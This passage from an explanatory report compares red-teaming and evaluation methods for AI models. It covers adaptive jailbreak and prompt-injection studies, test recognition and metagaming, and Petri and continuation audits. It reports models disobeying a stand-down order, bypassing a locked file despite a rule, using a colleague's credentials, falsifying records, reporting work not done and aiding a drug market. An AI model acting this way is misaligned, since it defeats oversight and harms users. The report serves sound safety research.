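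ATLAS has a broader standard of evidence. Since 2025 it has given each technique one of three maturity levels, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define as follows:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- *Realized*: a real attacker has used it in an incident involving such a system.

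Only the "Realized" entries in ATLAS are operational data. A tester who treats every entry as an observed threat will overestimate how much anyone knows about real attackers. Using only the "Realized" entries, however, will miss attacks that researchers have already shown to work. The levels also don't measure how common or harmful a technique is. One incident is enough to make a technique "Realized", and a "Feasible" technique may be in use without anyone having noticed.

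ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase of a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The whole catalogue had 112 techniques and sub-techniques in October 2025. MITRE now updates it monthly and has started a series of rapid reports on major incidents.

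The same project wrote code for rehearsing some of the attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Testers can run the same attack on different models, which makes the results easy to compare. But an attack that runs the same way each time is static, even if it is based on a recent incident.

### Google's mixture of observed and expected attacks

Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, say that Google's AI red team imitates attacks the company's threat intelligence teams see today and also prepares for new ones that attackers might try. The team first decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and then works out how they would attack. It uses current research to separate practical attacks from those that are still too theoretical.

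In the team's experience, most AI security problems appear only after a model becomes part of a product and can take actions or read sensitive information. The AI specialists therefore sometimes work with Google's conventional red team, which might first break into an internal system so that they can attack the AI from there. They keep a detailed log of each exercise and afterwards compare it with what the defenders detected. Unlike TIBER-EU's testers, who may encounter real data on live systems, they use made-up accounts and never have access to real customer data.

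In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote that red teams need to invent attacks because real attacks on AI have been rare "so far", whereas conventional defences draw on many past breaches. If there are few attacks to copy, a red team that only copies will soon run out of tests. Real attacks may be more common than they appear, since Google can only count those that someone noticed. The article describes Google's methods but reports no results, so it does not show how well combining copied and invented attacks works.

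### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Suppose that 95% of past attempts to defraud the shop's agent used trick A and 5% used trick B. The shop stops A completely, but B still works one time in five. If fraudsters kept to their old habits, the share of attempts that succeed would be

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01,

or 1%. But a fraudster who fails with A has every reason to try B. Once they have all switched, 20% of attempts will succeed, although the agent is no worse than before.

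Attackers look for the kind of question the agent handles worst, so in the earlier notation their success rate rises from the average, Σ *w*ₛ*p*ₛ, towards the largest *p*ₛ they can find. Ordinary customers' habits change too, but someone asking about a late parcel isn't searching for the agent's weaknesses.

Attackers also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

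However, repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If staff have an independent 5% chance of spotting each attempt, the chance that 100 attempts all go unnoticed is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This is one reason to test detection even when prevention looks strong. Detection helps much less against an attacker who needs only two attempts.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

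To measure how much difference adaptation makes, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted its attacks to each defence and gave them ample computing power.

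Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attacks. Two defences that change the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on the same benchmark. For a third defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, failed 71% of the time.

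The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69% and the static attack in none. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so the 100% figure does not measure how far one determined person would get.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation where they could, so their attack success rates are not comparable across defences. They also wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and sometimes gave the attacker information an outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. The results are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but they do not predict what share of real attacks will succeed.

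Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker but was not essential. Against a defence called MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

### A smaller gap, measured on different cases

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive prompt injection against seven defences for agents. It recorded the highest success rate of any attack against each defence, then averaged these rates across the defences. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked best against static attacks, including PIGuard and MELON.

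The static and adaptive results are not directly comparable. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks take far more computing. They chose the 40 from cases in which a static attack had already worked on the undefended model, so some of the increase may come from selecting cases that are harder to defend. Running the static attacks on the same 40 would show how much.

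Forty cases is also a small sample, so an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65% on cases of that kind.

Both studies tested PIGuard and MELON, but Nasr and colleagues reached attack success rates of 71% against PIGuard and 95% against MELON. The studies used different models, cases and attacks, and any of these could explain the difference. A developer who quotes an attack success rate for a defence should therefore also say which model it protected and who was attacking it.

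### Anthropic's models under static and adaptive attack

The first two studies tested added defences, often on small or older models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic models with their own safety training. He used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. He first compared Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added the newer Fable 5.1.

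The static attacks applied six fixed disguises to every request. One-shot persuasion rewrote the request once, without feedback from the model. The adaptive search revised its prompts based on the model's replies.

| Confirmed successes | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
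| Adaptive search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion and adaptive search together | 902 of 15,652 (5.76%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.72%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.19%) |

Franco's headline figures for these models, 5.76%, 2.72% and 8.19%, come from the last row. Half of the attempts behind them used persuasion that never adapted, so they are not the success rates of adaptive attacks alone. The adaptive search succeeded more often on its own.

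The static rates are also hard to interpret because each request appears six times in the denominator. Against Opus 4.8, adaptive search was 50 times as successful per attempt. The 80 static successes could have involved up to 80 different requests, or 1% of the 7,826, so adaptive search may have been only about eight times as successful per request. Against Fable 5, it was about 139 times as successful per attempt, but the per-request figure could be as low as 23. One adaptive "attempt" can also include many prompts, so part of the advantage may come from having more tries.

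Just over half of the successful searches against Fable 5 succeeded at their first step, and Franco concludes that further steps bring attackers diminishing returns. This makes it harder for defenders to catch attackers by looking for many failed attempts.

Fable 5's low rate is also partly due to how often it didn't reply. It answered 56% of the attempts in the last row of the table, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. Not replying does protect against attacks, but Franco's result suggests that Fable 5 was not much harder to attack than Opus 4.8 when it did reply.

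The true rates could be higher than these, because the judges saw only answers that an initial automated scorer had flagged and could not catch any it missed. The rates could also be lower, because Franco tested the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, which he expects to reduce attackers' success.

### Adaptive tests can be narrow as well

An adaptive attack covers only what its search happens to find. He et al. trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful prompt injections, and it settled on variations of two approaches. They then trained a defence on its attacks. This lowered the average success rate of static attacks the defence had not seen from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a different adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time.

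The researchers then rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. Over five rounds of training, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack against the resulting defences fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward for variety, it rose from 20% to 25%. Both runs ended at similar levels, so the trend is better evidence for variety than the final scores. The defence that He and colleagues built on this idea kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, which means at most three successes per attack in 40 cases. The same researchers designed the defence and chose the attacks.

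In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) show that a safeguard's measured effectiveness can depend heavily on the choice of attacker. They tested seven safeguards around an older open model. A guard model (a second model that screens requests and answers) cut the success rate of one adaptive attack from 74% to 3%. A second adaptive attack, with a thirtieth of the computing budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard. A developer who had run only the first test would have underestimated the second attack's success rate by a factor of about six.

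They also tested the common assumption that several imperfect safeguards combine into a strong defence. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the full set of safeguards let through more attacks than tests of the separate parts had predicted. This is a good reason to attack the whole system, as TIBER-EU and Google do, although the results come from small, older models and may not carry over to current ones.

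### What passing the old attacks is worth

Nasr and colleagues say that success on static tests gives only a "false sense of security", because real attacks will inevitably differ from the ones tested. If they are right, a developer might ask why anyone should keep a library of old attacks.

One reason is that old attacks take almost no effort to reuse. Someone has to work out how to defeat a new defence, but anyone can then copy a prompt that works. People with no skill or patience can therefore break a model that is vulnerable to a published attack. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. A successful adaptive attack can also quickly become a known one if the person who finds it posts it online.

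Old weaknesses can also return. One-shot persuasion, an established technique, had almost stopped working on Fable 5, where it succeeded 0.42% of the time. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded 7.63% of the time, about 18 times as often. A developer could catch such a change by rerunning old methods before release. Franco used a newer model to write the persuasive prompts for Fable 5.1, which could explain part of the increase, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

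The old method revealed this change because Franco applied it anew to each request. Reusing the exact prompts that had worked against an earlier model might not have revealed it, because the models had different weaknesses. Exploit development was among the worst areas for Opus 4.8, with 21.9% of the persuasion and adaptive attempts succeeding, but neither Fable model failed there. Fable 5.1's worst area was psychological manipulation, at 45.6%.

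A system therefore needs to withstand known attacks, but that is not enough. How much protection this provides depends on how often real attackers reuse old methods, which none of these studies measured. The available evidence is indirect. Earlier research cited by He and colleagues showed that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine earlier strategies. This suggests that new attacks are less novel than they look, but it does not show which attacks criminals choose or how often they use them.

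The ATT&CK catalogue is weak evidence that attack methods recur in conventional security. In April 2026, its section on business networks sorted the behaviour of 174 groups and 821 pieces of software into 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. There are more groups and pieces of software than categories, so some methods must recur. But a category can be broad enough to include both an old attack and a new variation that gets past the defence, and the catalogue does not count how often anyone used a method.

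A company could try to use its own attack records to estimate how often attackers reuse methods, but the estimate would probably be too high because defenders are more likely to notice methods they already know. The company could reduce this bias by examining a random sample of traffic as well as its alerts, but if attacks are as rare as Google reports, it would need a very large sample to find any.

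## Making invented tests resemble real use

To cover attacks that have never happened, or refund frauds that no customer has thought of, testers have to invent them because there are no records to replay. But models often recognise invented situations, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's exercise.

### How recognition distorts a result

Suppose the shop's agent grants 5% of fraudulent refund requests when it takes the customer for real, but only 0.5% when it suspects a test. It suspects 95% of the shop's tests and 5% of its real customers. The tests will show a rate of

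0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.725%,

but the rate in real use will be

0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.775%,

more than six times as high. Running more tests of the same kind will not help, because the agent will suspect those too.

In general, if *a* is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and *p* is its rate of misbehaviour, then

test rate − real rate = (*a* in tests − *a* in real use) × (*p* when suspicious − *p* when not).

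The error disappears if either bracket is zero, which happens when a test makes the model no more suspicious than real use does, or when it measures something that suspicion does not affect. A test therefore doesn't have to fool the model every time.

The error usually makes a model look safer than it is, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for making its tests more realistic. However, a model that believes nothing real is at stake may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. OpenAI adds that a model can correctly recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want, for example by deciding that it should obey every instruction when they hope it will refuse a dangerous one.

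### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, in replayed ones, and in a set of traditional tests. Some of these tests looked for scheming or cheating, and others measured ability in coding, mathematics and research. The researchers used three measures:

- *Detection when asked*: a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole transcript and classified it as real use or an evaluation.
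- *Stated awareness*: a monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- *Metagaming*: a monitor looked for reasoning about how the model might be graded or overseen, beyond anything in the task's own story.

OpenAI borrowed the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden checks will catch its shortcut, even if its reasoning never addresses whether the task is real.

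| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The figures of 98.9–100% therefore show that these particular tests are easy to recognise, but not that every invented test must be, because tests such as competition mathematics problems were not written to look like customers' questions.

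The 26.8% for stated awareness pools 15 tests for scheming, but nearly all of it comes from a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations. That test supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 runs, and the model stated its suspicion in 43.7% of that test's runs. In eight of the other tests, it never stated any.

The truth probably lies between these measures, because a model may miss clues that it would find if asked, and may notice clues without writing about them. The second possibility is hard to rule out. OpenAI repeatedly tested whether its older model o3 would falsify records as training progressed. Between the end of its capability training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

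Replay came close to real use on all three measures. Stated awareness appeared in about 54 of 299,000 real replies and 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The comparison was also easy for replay because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own traffic, so it does not show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies.

Tests selected from real prompts, such as OpenAI's challenging prompts, can share this realism without being representative. Williams and colleagues did not report how often models recognise the challenging prompts as tests.

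### Petri, where one model plays everyone else

Testers can produce invented situations quickly with Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic. It uses one model, the auditor, to test another, the target. The tester gives the auditor a short "seed instruction" describing what to look for. The auditor then makes up a scenario, writes the user's messages, and invents a reply whenever the target calls a tool. A third model judges how the target behaved.

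The shop could use Petri to test whether its agent will pay a fraudster who files forty claims in one night. The auditor would write the agent's standing instructions, play the fraudster, and invent results when the agent searches a nonexistent order database. If the agent refused, the auditor could go back a few messages and try another approach, which starts a new branch of the audit.

This lets Petri cover situations that records don't, so a tester can try out the refund tool before any customer has used it. But another model writes everything the target sees. A real customer might write two misspelt lines and leave out the order number, while an auditor is more likely to write a tidy paragraph and return a database entry with every field filled in.

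### Telling a test from a real transcript

A tester can measure how noticeable such clues are by showing a judge pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge takes the test transcript for the real one. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) compares this measure with asking a model to rate a single transcript's realism from 0 to 10. The model sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. The win rate varied more smoothly, so small improvements were easier to detect.

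They then gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy from. In 50 audits of coding agents facing an impossible task, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target's cheating rate did not change significantly. Cheating may not depend on realism in these scenarios, or the audits may not yet have been realistic enough to affect it. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain that a situation is real.

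Real materials helped much less when the scenario was extraordinary. In one audit, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. With the real materials alone, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3%.

A companion post, *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, reports a similar limit for ordinary chat. Giving the auditor a tool that imitated real users' prompts raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47%, but did not improve the win rate of the whole audit. The judge still detected the harmful subject and the neat way the story unfolded, whereas real people in a crisis rarely describe it so neatly.

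When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked harmful WildChat conversations as the real ones less often than ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate can therefore mean that a scenario is rare or alarming rather than badly simulated by the auditor. For the same reason, real prompts selected for harm, like the challenging prompts, may look more like a test than the traffic they came from.

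### Revising each action and using a real harness

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two remedies. The first, critique refinement, revises each of the auditor's messages and tool replies before the target sees it. A copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like part of a test, the auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use.

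In the main experiment, the auditor did this with four drafts in parallel and revised each twice, so it wrote twelve versions of every action. The four winners then met in a knockout. Over 149 scenarios, the realism win rate changed as follows:

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
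| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Each target model judged its own audits against real transcripts, so the figures for Opus 4.8 may be lower because it is a better judge, not because its audits were worse. Even after the improvement, Opus 4.8 picked out the real transcript 93% of the time.

Because the same model also helped to revise the audits, some of the gain may come from fitting them to that model's judgments. In a partly independent check that supports the method, one of the researchers rated 65 transcripts for stated awareness, almost always without knowing which model or method had produced them. The ratings were lower with critique refinement for all four targets.

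Revising a draft helped far more than writing extra ones. With Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision to a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, but choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that the auditor can remove a flaw identified in a critique, but may repeat it when writing a new draft.

The other remedy, DISH, puts the target in a real coding-agent harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. According to the program's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Dish*, the target then sees the same system prompt and tool definitions as in production, and the auditor addresses it as a human user would.

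On 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. DISH did not reduce stated awareness, but critique refinement did, and using both gave the highest win rate for every target.

Most of those coding scenarios were dramatic, such as one that gave the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere. To separate the effect of the scenario from that of its surroundings, Ahlqvist and colleagues also started audits with the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions and compared each result with the original session. Neither remedy alone brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. So the simulated surroundings still reveal that it is an audit, even when the task is real and mundane.

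### When the decisive moment never arrives

The revisions made audits more realistic but less faithful to the tester's instructions. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score each audit from 0 to 1 for how well it carried out its seed instruction. The average score fell for all four targets, modestly for three of them and from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5's larger loss came from the critiques it wrote. On ten of the worst-affected scenarios, the score recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, but not when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the target or chose between versions. GPT-5.5 took the specific aim of the audit into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's advice could make a message more believable while removing the reason for sending it.

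One scenario shows how this can affect a result. GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and had a single tool that could alert the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found that the plant was reporting false figures and sent an alert. It stood down when the regional director ordered it to. It then learned that a false report would reach the regulator within an hour, and sent a second alert despite the order.

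In the more realistic version, emissions stayed within the permit, the plant manager was available, and nobody ordered the model to stand down. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the remaining decisions to management. This is better behaviour, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would now obey the director, because the situation that led it to disobey never arose.

The same thing happened in many of the audits where GPT-5.5's behaviour seemed to improve most. Judges rated how concerning its behaviour was on a ten-point scale, and their scores fell by 0.43 points, compared with 0.42 points in the audits that followed their instructions closely. An audit can score highly for following its instructions because it includes the right plant, tool and role, but still leave out the moment it was meant to test.

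Realistic audits also took longer to reach what they were meant to test. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%, and a few of those consisted entirely of routine work.

These audits found other failures. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. When the ordinary audit made this explicit, Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the realistic version, its instructions read like ordinary retail software and the customer asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 returned a ranked list of dealers and recognised the problem only one turn later. Serious cases of it going along with legitimate-looking requests appeared in 19 transcripts, up from 4. Opus 4.8 more often reported work it had not done, such as sending an email when it had no email tool.

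Critique refinement therefore changed which situations the audits covered, adding gradual and plausible requests but losing some of the acute crises. The losses matter most for preparedness, because the method favours tests that look most like deployment, and a crisis with no precedent will look unusual however well the auditor simulates it. Selecting for realism moves invented tests back towards situations with a large *w*ₛ, in the earlier notation, which records already cover well.

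Making a test more realistic does not always come at the expense of what it was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the audit kept close to its instructions. But when misbehaviour falls after a test becomes more realistic, the reason remains unclear. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an earlier study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to near zero when testers made the environments more realistic and encouraged misbehaviour less. The original tests may have exaggerated the problem, or the new ones may have stopped giving the agents a reason to misbehave.

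### More attempts instead of more realism

A tester with spare compute could let the auditor keep trying instead of using critique refinement. To compare the two approaches, Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it start new branches, which used roughly as much compute as critique refinement. A typical audit had eight branches for Sonnet 4.6, nine for Opus 4.8 and five for GPT-5.5.

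The most concerning branch of each audit showed worse behaviour, on average, than a single audit with critique refinement, but it was also far less realistic. Even the most realistic branches were less realistic than audits with critique refinement. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branches had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons.

Some of the extra misbehaviour came from branches that strayed from their instructions. The first branch usually followed its instructions well, but from the fourth onwards the average score for following them was only about 0.5 or lower. Among branches that stayed close to their instructions, the advantage over critique refinement nearly vanished for Sonnet 4.6 (0.36 versus 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1).

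Choosing the worst of eight branches also raises the score by chance, because the highest of eight randomly varying scores will usually be above average. That is acceptable when searching for failures, but not when estimating how often they occur. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend more branches for drawing out as much misbehaviour as possible, because current models rarely appear to game such tests. They recommend realism for testers who are worried about gaming.

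### Continuing a real coding session

Continuation audits avoid part of this trade-off by starting with a real record and inventing only what comes next. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested the idea on public records of people working with coding agents. They looked for overeagerness, where an agent takes surprising or reckless steps in pursuit of its user's goal.

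For each session, a model picks a natural stopping point at the end of one of the original agent's turns. An auditor then takes over as the user and supplies the tool results, while the model under test replaces the agent. The auditor steers the work towards an invented situation, such as a locked file that the agent needs to edit. Judges read the whole transcript but score only what the model under test does after it takes over. In OpenAI's replay, by contrast, the model under test answers a real user's message.

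Lim and Neo started from 100 sessions with no known misbehaviour and ran three situations on three models, for a total of 900 audits. To check realism, they compared 90 of the audits with 30 other real sessions. The audits had a win rate of 0.42, close to the 0.43 for the sessions they started from. Petri audits invented from scratch for the same situations had a win rate of 0.29. In five of the 900 audits, the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, but it never stated this outright.

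This is encouraging, but those 90 audits came from only ten sessions. The choice of session explained 92% of the variation in their win rates, so they provide much less evidence than audits of 90 separate sessions would. Each transcript also began with genuine material and had at most three invented exchanges, which makes the invented part easy to miss, although the model under test reads the same mixture.

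The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also played the auditor, and it may have missed more than other judges would. Audits invented from scratch had a win rate of 0.29 with this judge, while ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 0.02 with Opus 4.8 as the judge in the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues. The scenarios and real transcripts also differed between the studies, so comparing their win rates gives only weak evidence about which study's audits are more realistic.

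### What the continuation audits found

How often the models overstepped depended mostly on the situation:

| Audits with the behaviour, out of 100 for each model | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Bypassed the protection on a locked file | 87–94 |
| Changed files when the user had only asked questions | 6–31 |
| Used a colleague's credentials | 1–6 |

Kimi K3 had the highest figure for the questions. That figure includes edits to comments and notes, which some users would not mind. When a person checked ten of these cases, three disagreements with the judge were about such edits.

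An agent might also see the lock on the file as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with an explicit project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing the lock altogether, though by the rule of three, their true rates in situations of this kind could still be as high as about 3%. Kimi K3 bypassed it in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it acknowledged the rule and then wrote, "I need to work around it."

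These percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the auditor set up the situations that tempted them. An agent that oversteps in 90% of tests with locked files might do so in one real session in twenty or one in ten thousand, depending on how often it encounters locked files.

The low figures for credentials could mislead in the opposite direction. In some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credentials, so it had no chance to misuse them. If it came across them in 20 audits out of 100 and used them in 5, the overall rate would be 5%, but the rate among audits where it had the chance would be 25%. GPT-5.5's power-station audit had the same problem. Lim and Neo accept this as a drawback of using an auditor that does not force events.

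The setting could also have been more authentic. The models had a mock version of Claude Code's system prompt instead of the real harness, and the auditor did not have full access to the code it was simulating. Every session had begun with a Claude Code agent, but none of the tested models was a Claude model, so they may have detected that another model had written "their" earlier replies. The check for evaluation awareness would have missed this.

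### Realism and breadth

The results show that realism and breadth are separate properties, and that a method can gain one while losing the other:

| Method | Realism | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Close to real use in chat | Recorded situations only |
| Challenging prompts | Real wording, but harmful subjects can look like tests | Recorded situations in which an earlier model failed |
| Ordinary Petri | Usually low | Any situation that a tester can describe |
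| Critique refinement | Higher, but well short of real use | Can lose the intended crisis |
| DISH | Somewhat higher for coding agents | Coding situations that a tester can describe |
| Continuation audits | Close to the source sessions in a small trial | Invented situations that can follow from a recorded one |

The last method suits the shop's refund fraud. The shop has no record of anyone filing forty claims in a night, but it has plenty of real complaints about lost parcels. An auditor could start from one of these and add a second claim, then a third, each with a different excuse. The shop would need to report how many audits reached the fortieth claim as well as how often the agent paid. Otherwise, an agent that never faced the fraud would appear to have resisted it.

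## Who holds the data and what is left out of it

The shop can base an audit on a real complaint about a lost parcel only if it is allowed to reuse it. The customer wrote in to get her money back, and she may also have mentioned her illness or her neighbour's name. Consent, privacy law and engineering limits all remove conversations before anyone draws a sample, including some that contain failures. Evaluators outside the company usually get no private records.

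### What OpenAI left out of its ChatGPT study

Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent the ChatGPT traffic that remained after their exclusions. They did not measure which failures the exclusions removed, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how people are likely to use each product.

| Left out | Failures that may disappear with it (inference) |
|---|---|
| People who don't allow reuse | Bad advice on matters people guard closely, such as a lawsuit or an illness; help for people with something to hide |
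| Temporary chats | Unsafe replies to questions that users did not want in their history |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Mistakes in long office tasks; leaks between colleagues with different access rights |
| API traffic, from other companies' software | Failures caused by another company's instructions or tools; automated misuse in bulk |
| Codex, the coding agent | Deleted files, exposed passwords and other damage done through tools |
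| Conversations with attachments | Misread scans and contracts; obedience to instructions hidden in a file |
| OpenAI employees' chats | Probably few, since staff may test the model more than ordinary users do |

If the shop built its agent on OpenAI's API, none of its customers' conversations could have entered the study. Excluding conversations with attachments matters for security, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a PDF and wait for someone to upload it. A sample without attachments contains no such cases. OpenAI left these conversations out because its software could not yet process them, so it could include them if the software improved.

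The study of the coding agent used only employees' runs for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. Employees probably know how the agent behaves better than customers do. The ChatGPT study also covered only "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, so it left out people who use the faster models.

The effect on a forecast depends on how much is missing and how different it is. If a share *e* of conversations is missing, and the model fails *k* times as often in those as in the rest, the true rate is

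1 + *e*(*k* − 1)

times the rate in the records. Suppose a fifth of conversations are missing and the model fails five times as often in them. The true rate is then 1.8 times the recorded one. Comparing the forecast with real traffic after release would not reveal the error, because OpenAI applied the same exclusions to that traffic. Its forecasts could be very accurate for the remaining slice and still be far too low for the whole product.

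OpenAI could check whether leaving out conversations with attachments affects the results by grading those conversations once its software can handle them. It could not run the same check on conversations from people who declined reuse without using their data in the way they declined.

### What de-identification removes

Before using any conversation, OpenAI's software removed account identifiers and other identifying details. If a customer wrote, "I'm Priya Shah, order 48213, and your driver left it at 12 Elm Road again," a de-identification program might change this to "I'm [NAME], order [NUMBER], and your driver left it at [ADDRESS] again." The complaint remains, but the agent can't look up the order, so a tester can't see whether it would refund the wrong person. The tester could restore the task by inserting a made-up name and order number and adding a matching entry to a mock database,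 but part of the record would then be invented.

Testing for some failures requires the original details. For example, text from which software has deleted every address can't be used to test whether a model gives away a neighbour's address. Missing details can also make it look as if a model failed when it didn't, as with the suspected false alarms about fabricated facts.

Nobody has isolated how much de-identification reduces realism. The detector classified replayed conversations as tests no more often than real ones, but it read de-identified text in both cases, so that result can't show whether the gaps look suspicious. The measures taken from the model's reasoning are more informative, because the model saw the user's original words in real use and the edited version in replay. It mentioned tests and oversight no more often in replay, which is mildly reassuring, although other differences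 between replay and the live product could have hidden an effect.

Deleting names does not guarantee privacy. A user who says she is the only vet on her island, and that her clinic burned down in March, has identified herself without giving her name.

### When a conversation counts as anonymous in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so a developer has good reason to ask whether de-identification has gone far enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works for consistent application of the law across Europe, addressed this question in July in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the guidelines, a tester checks whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from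 it. Data is anonymous if it passes all three checks and needs further analysis if it fails any of them.

The EDPB considers detailed records with many attributes easier to re-identify. A long conversation about someone's job, marriage and medication is presumably such a record, and it also provides the context that makes replay realistic.

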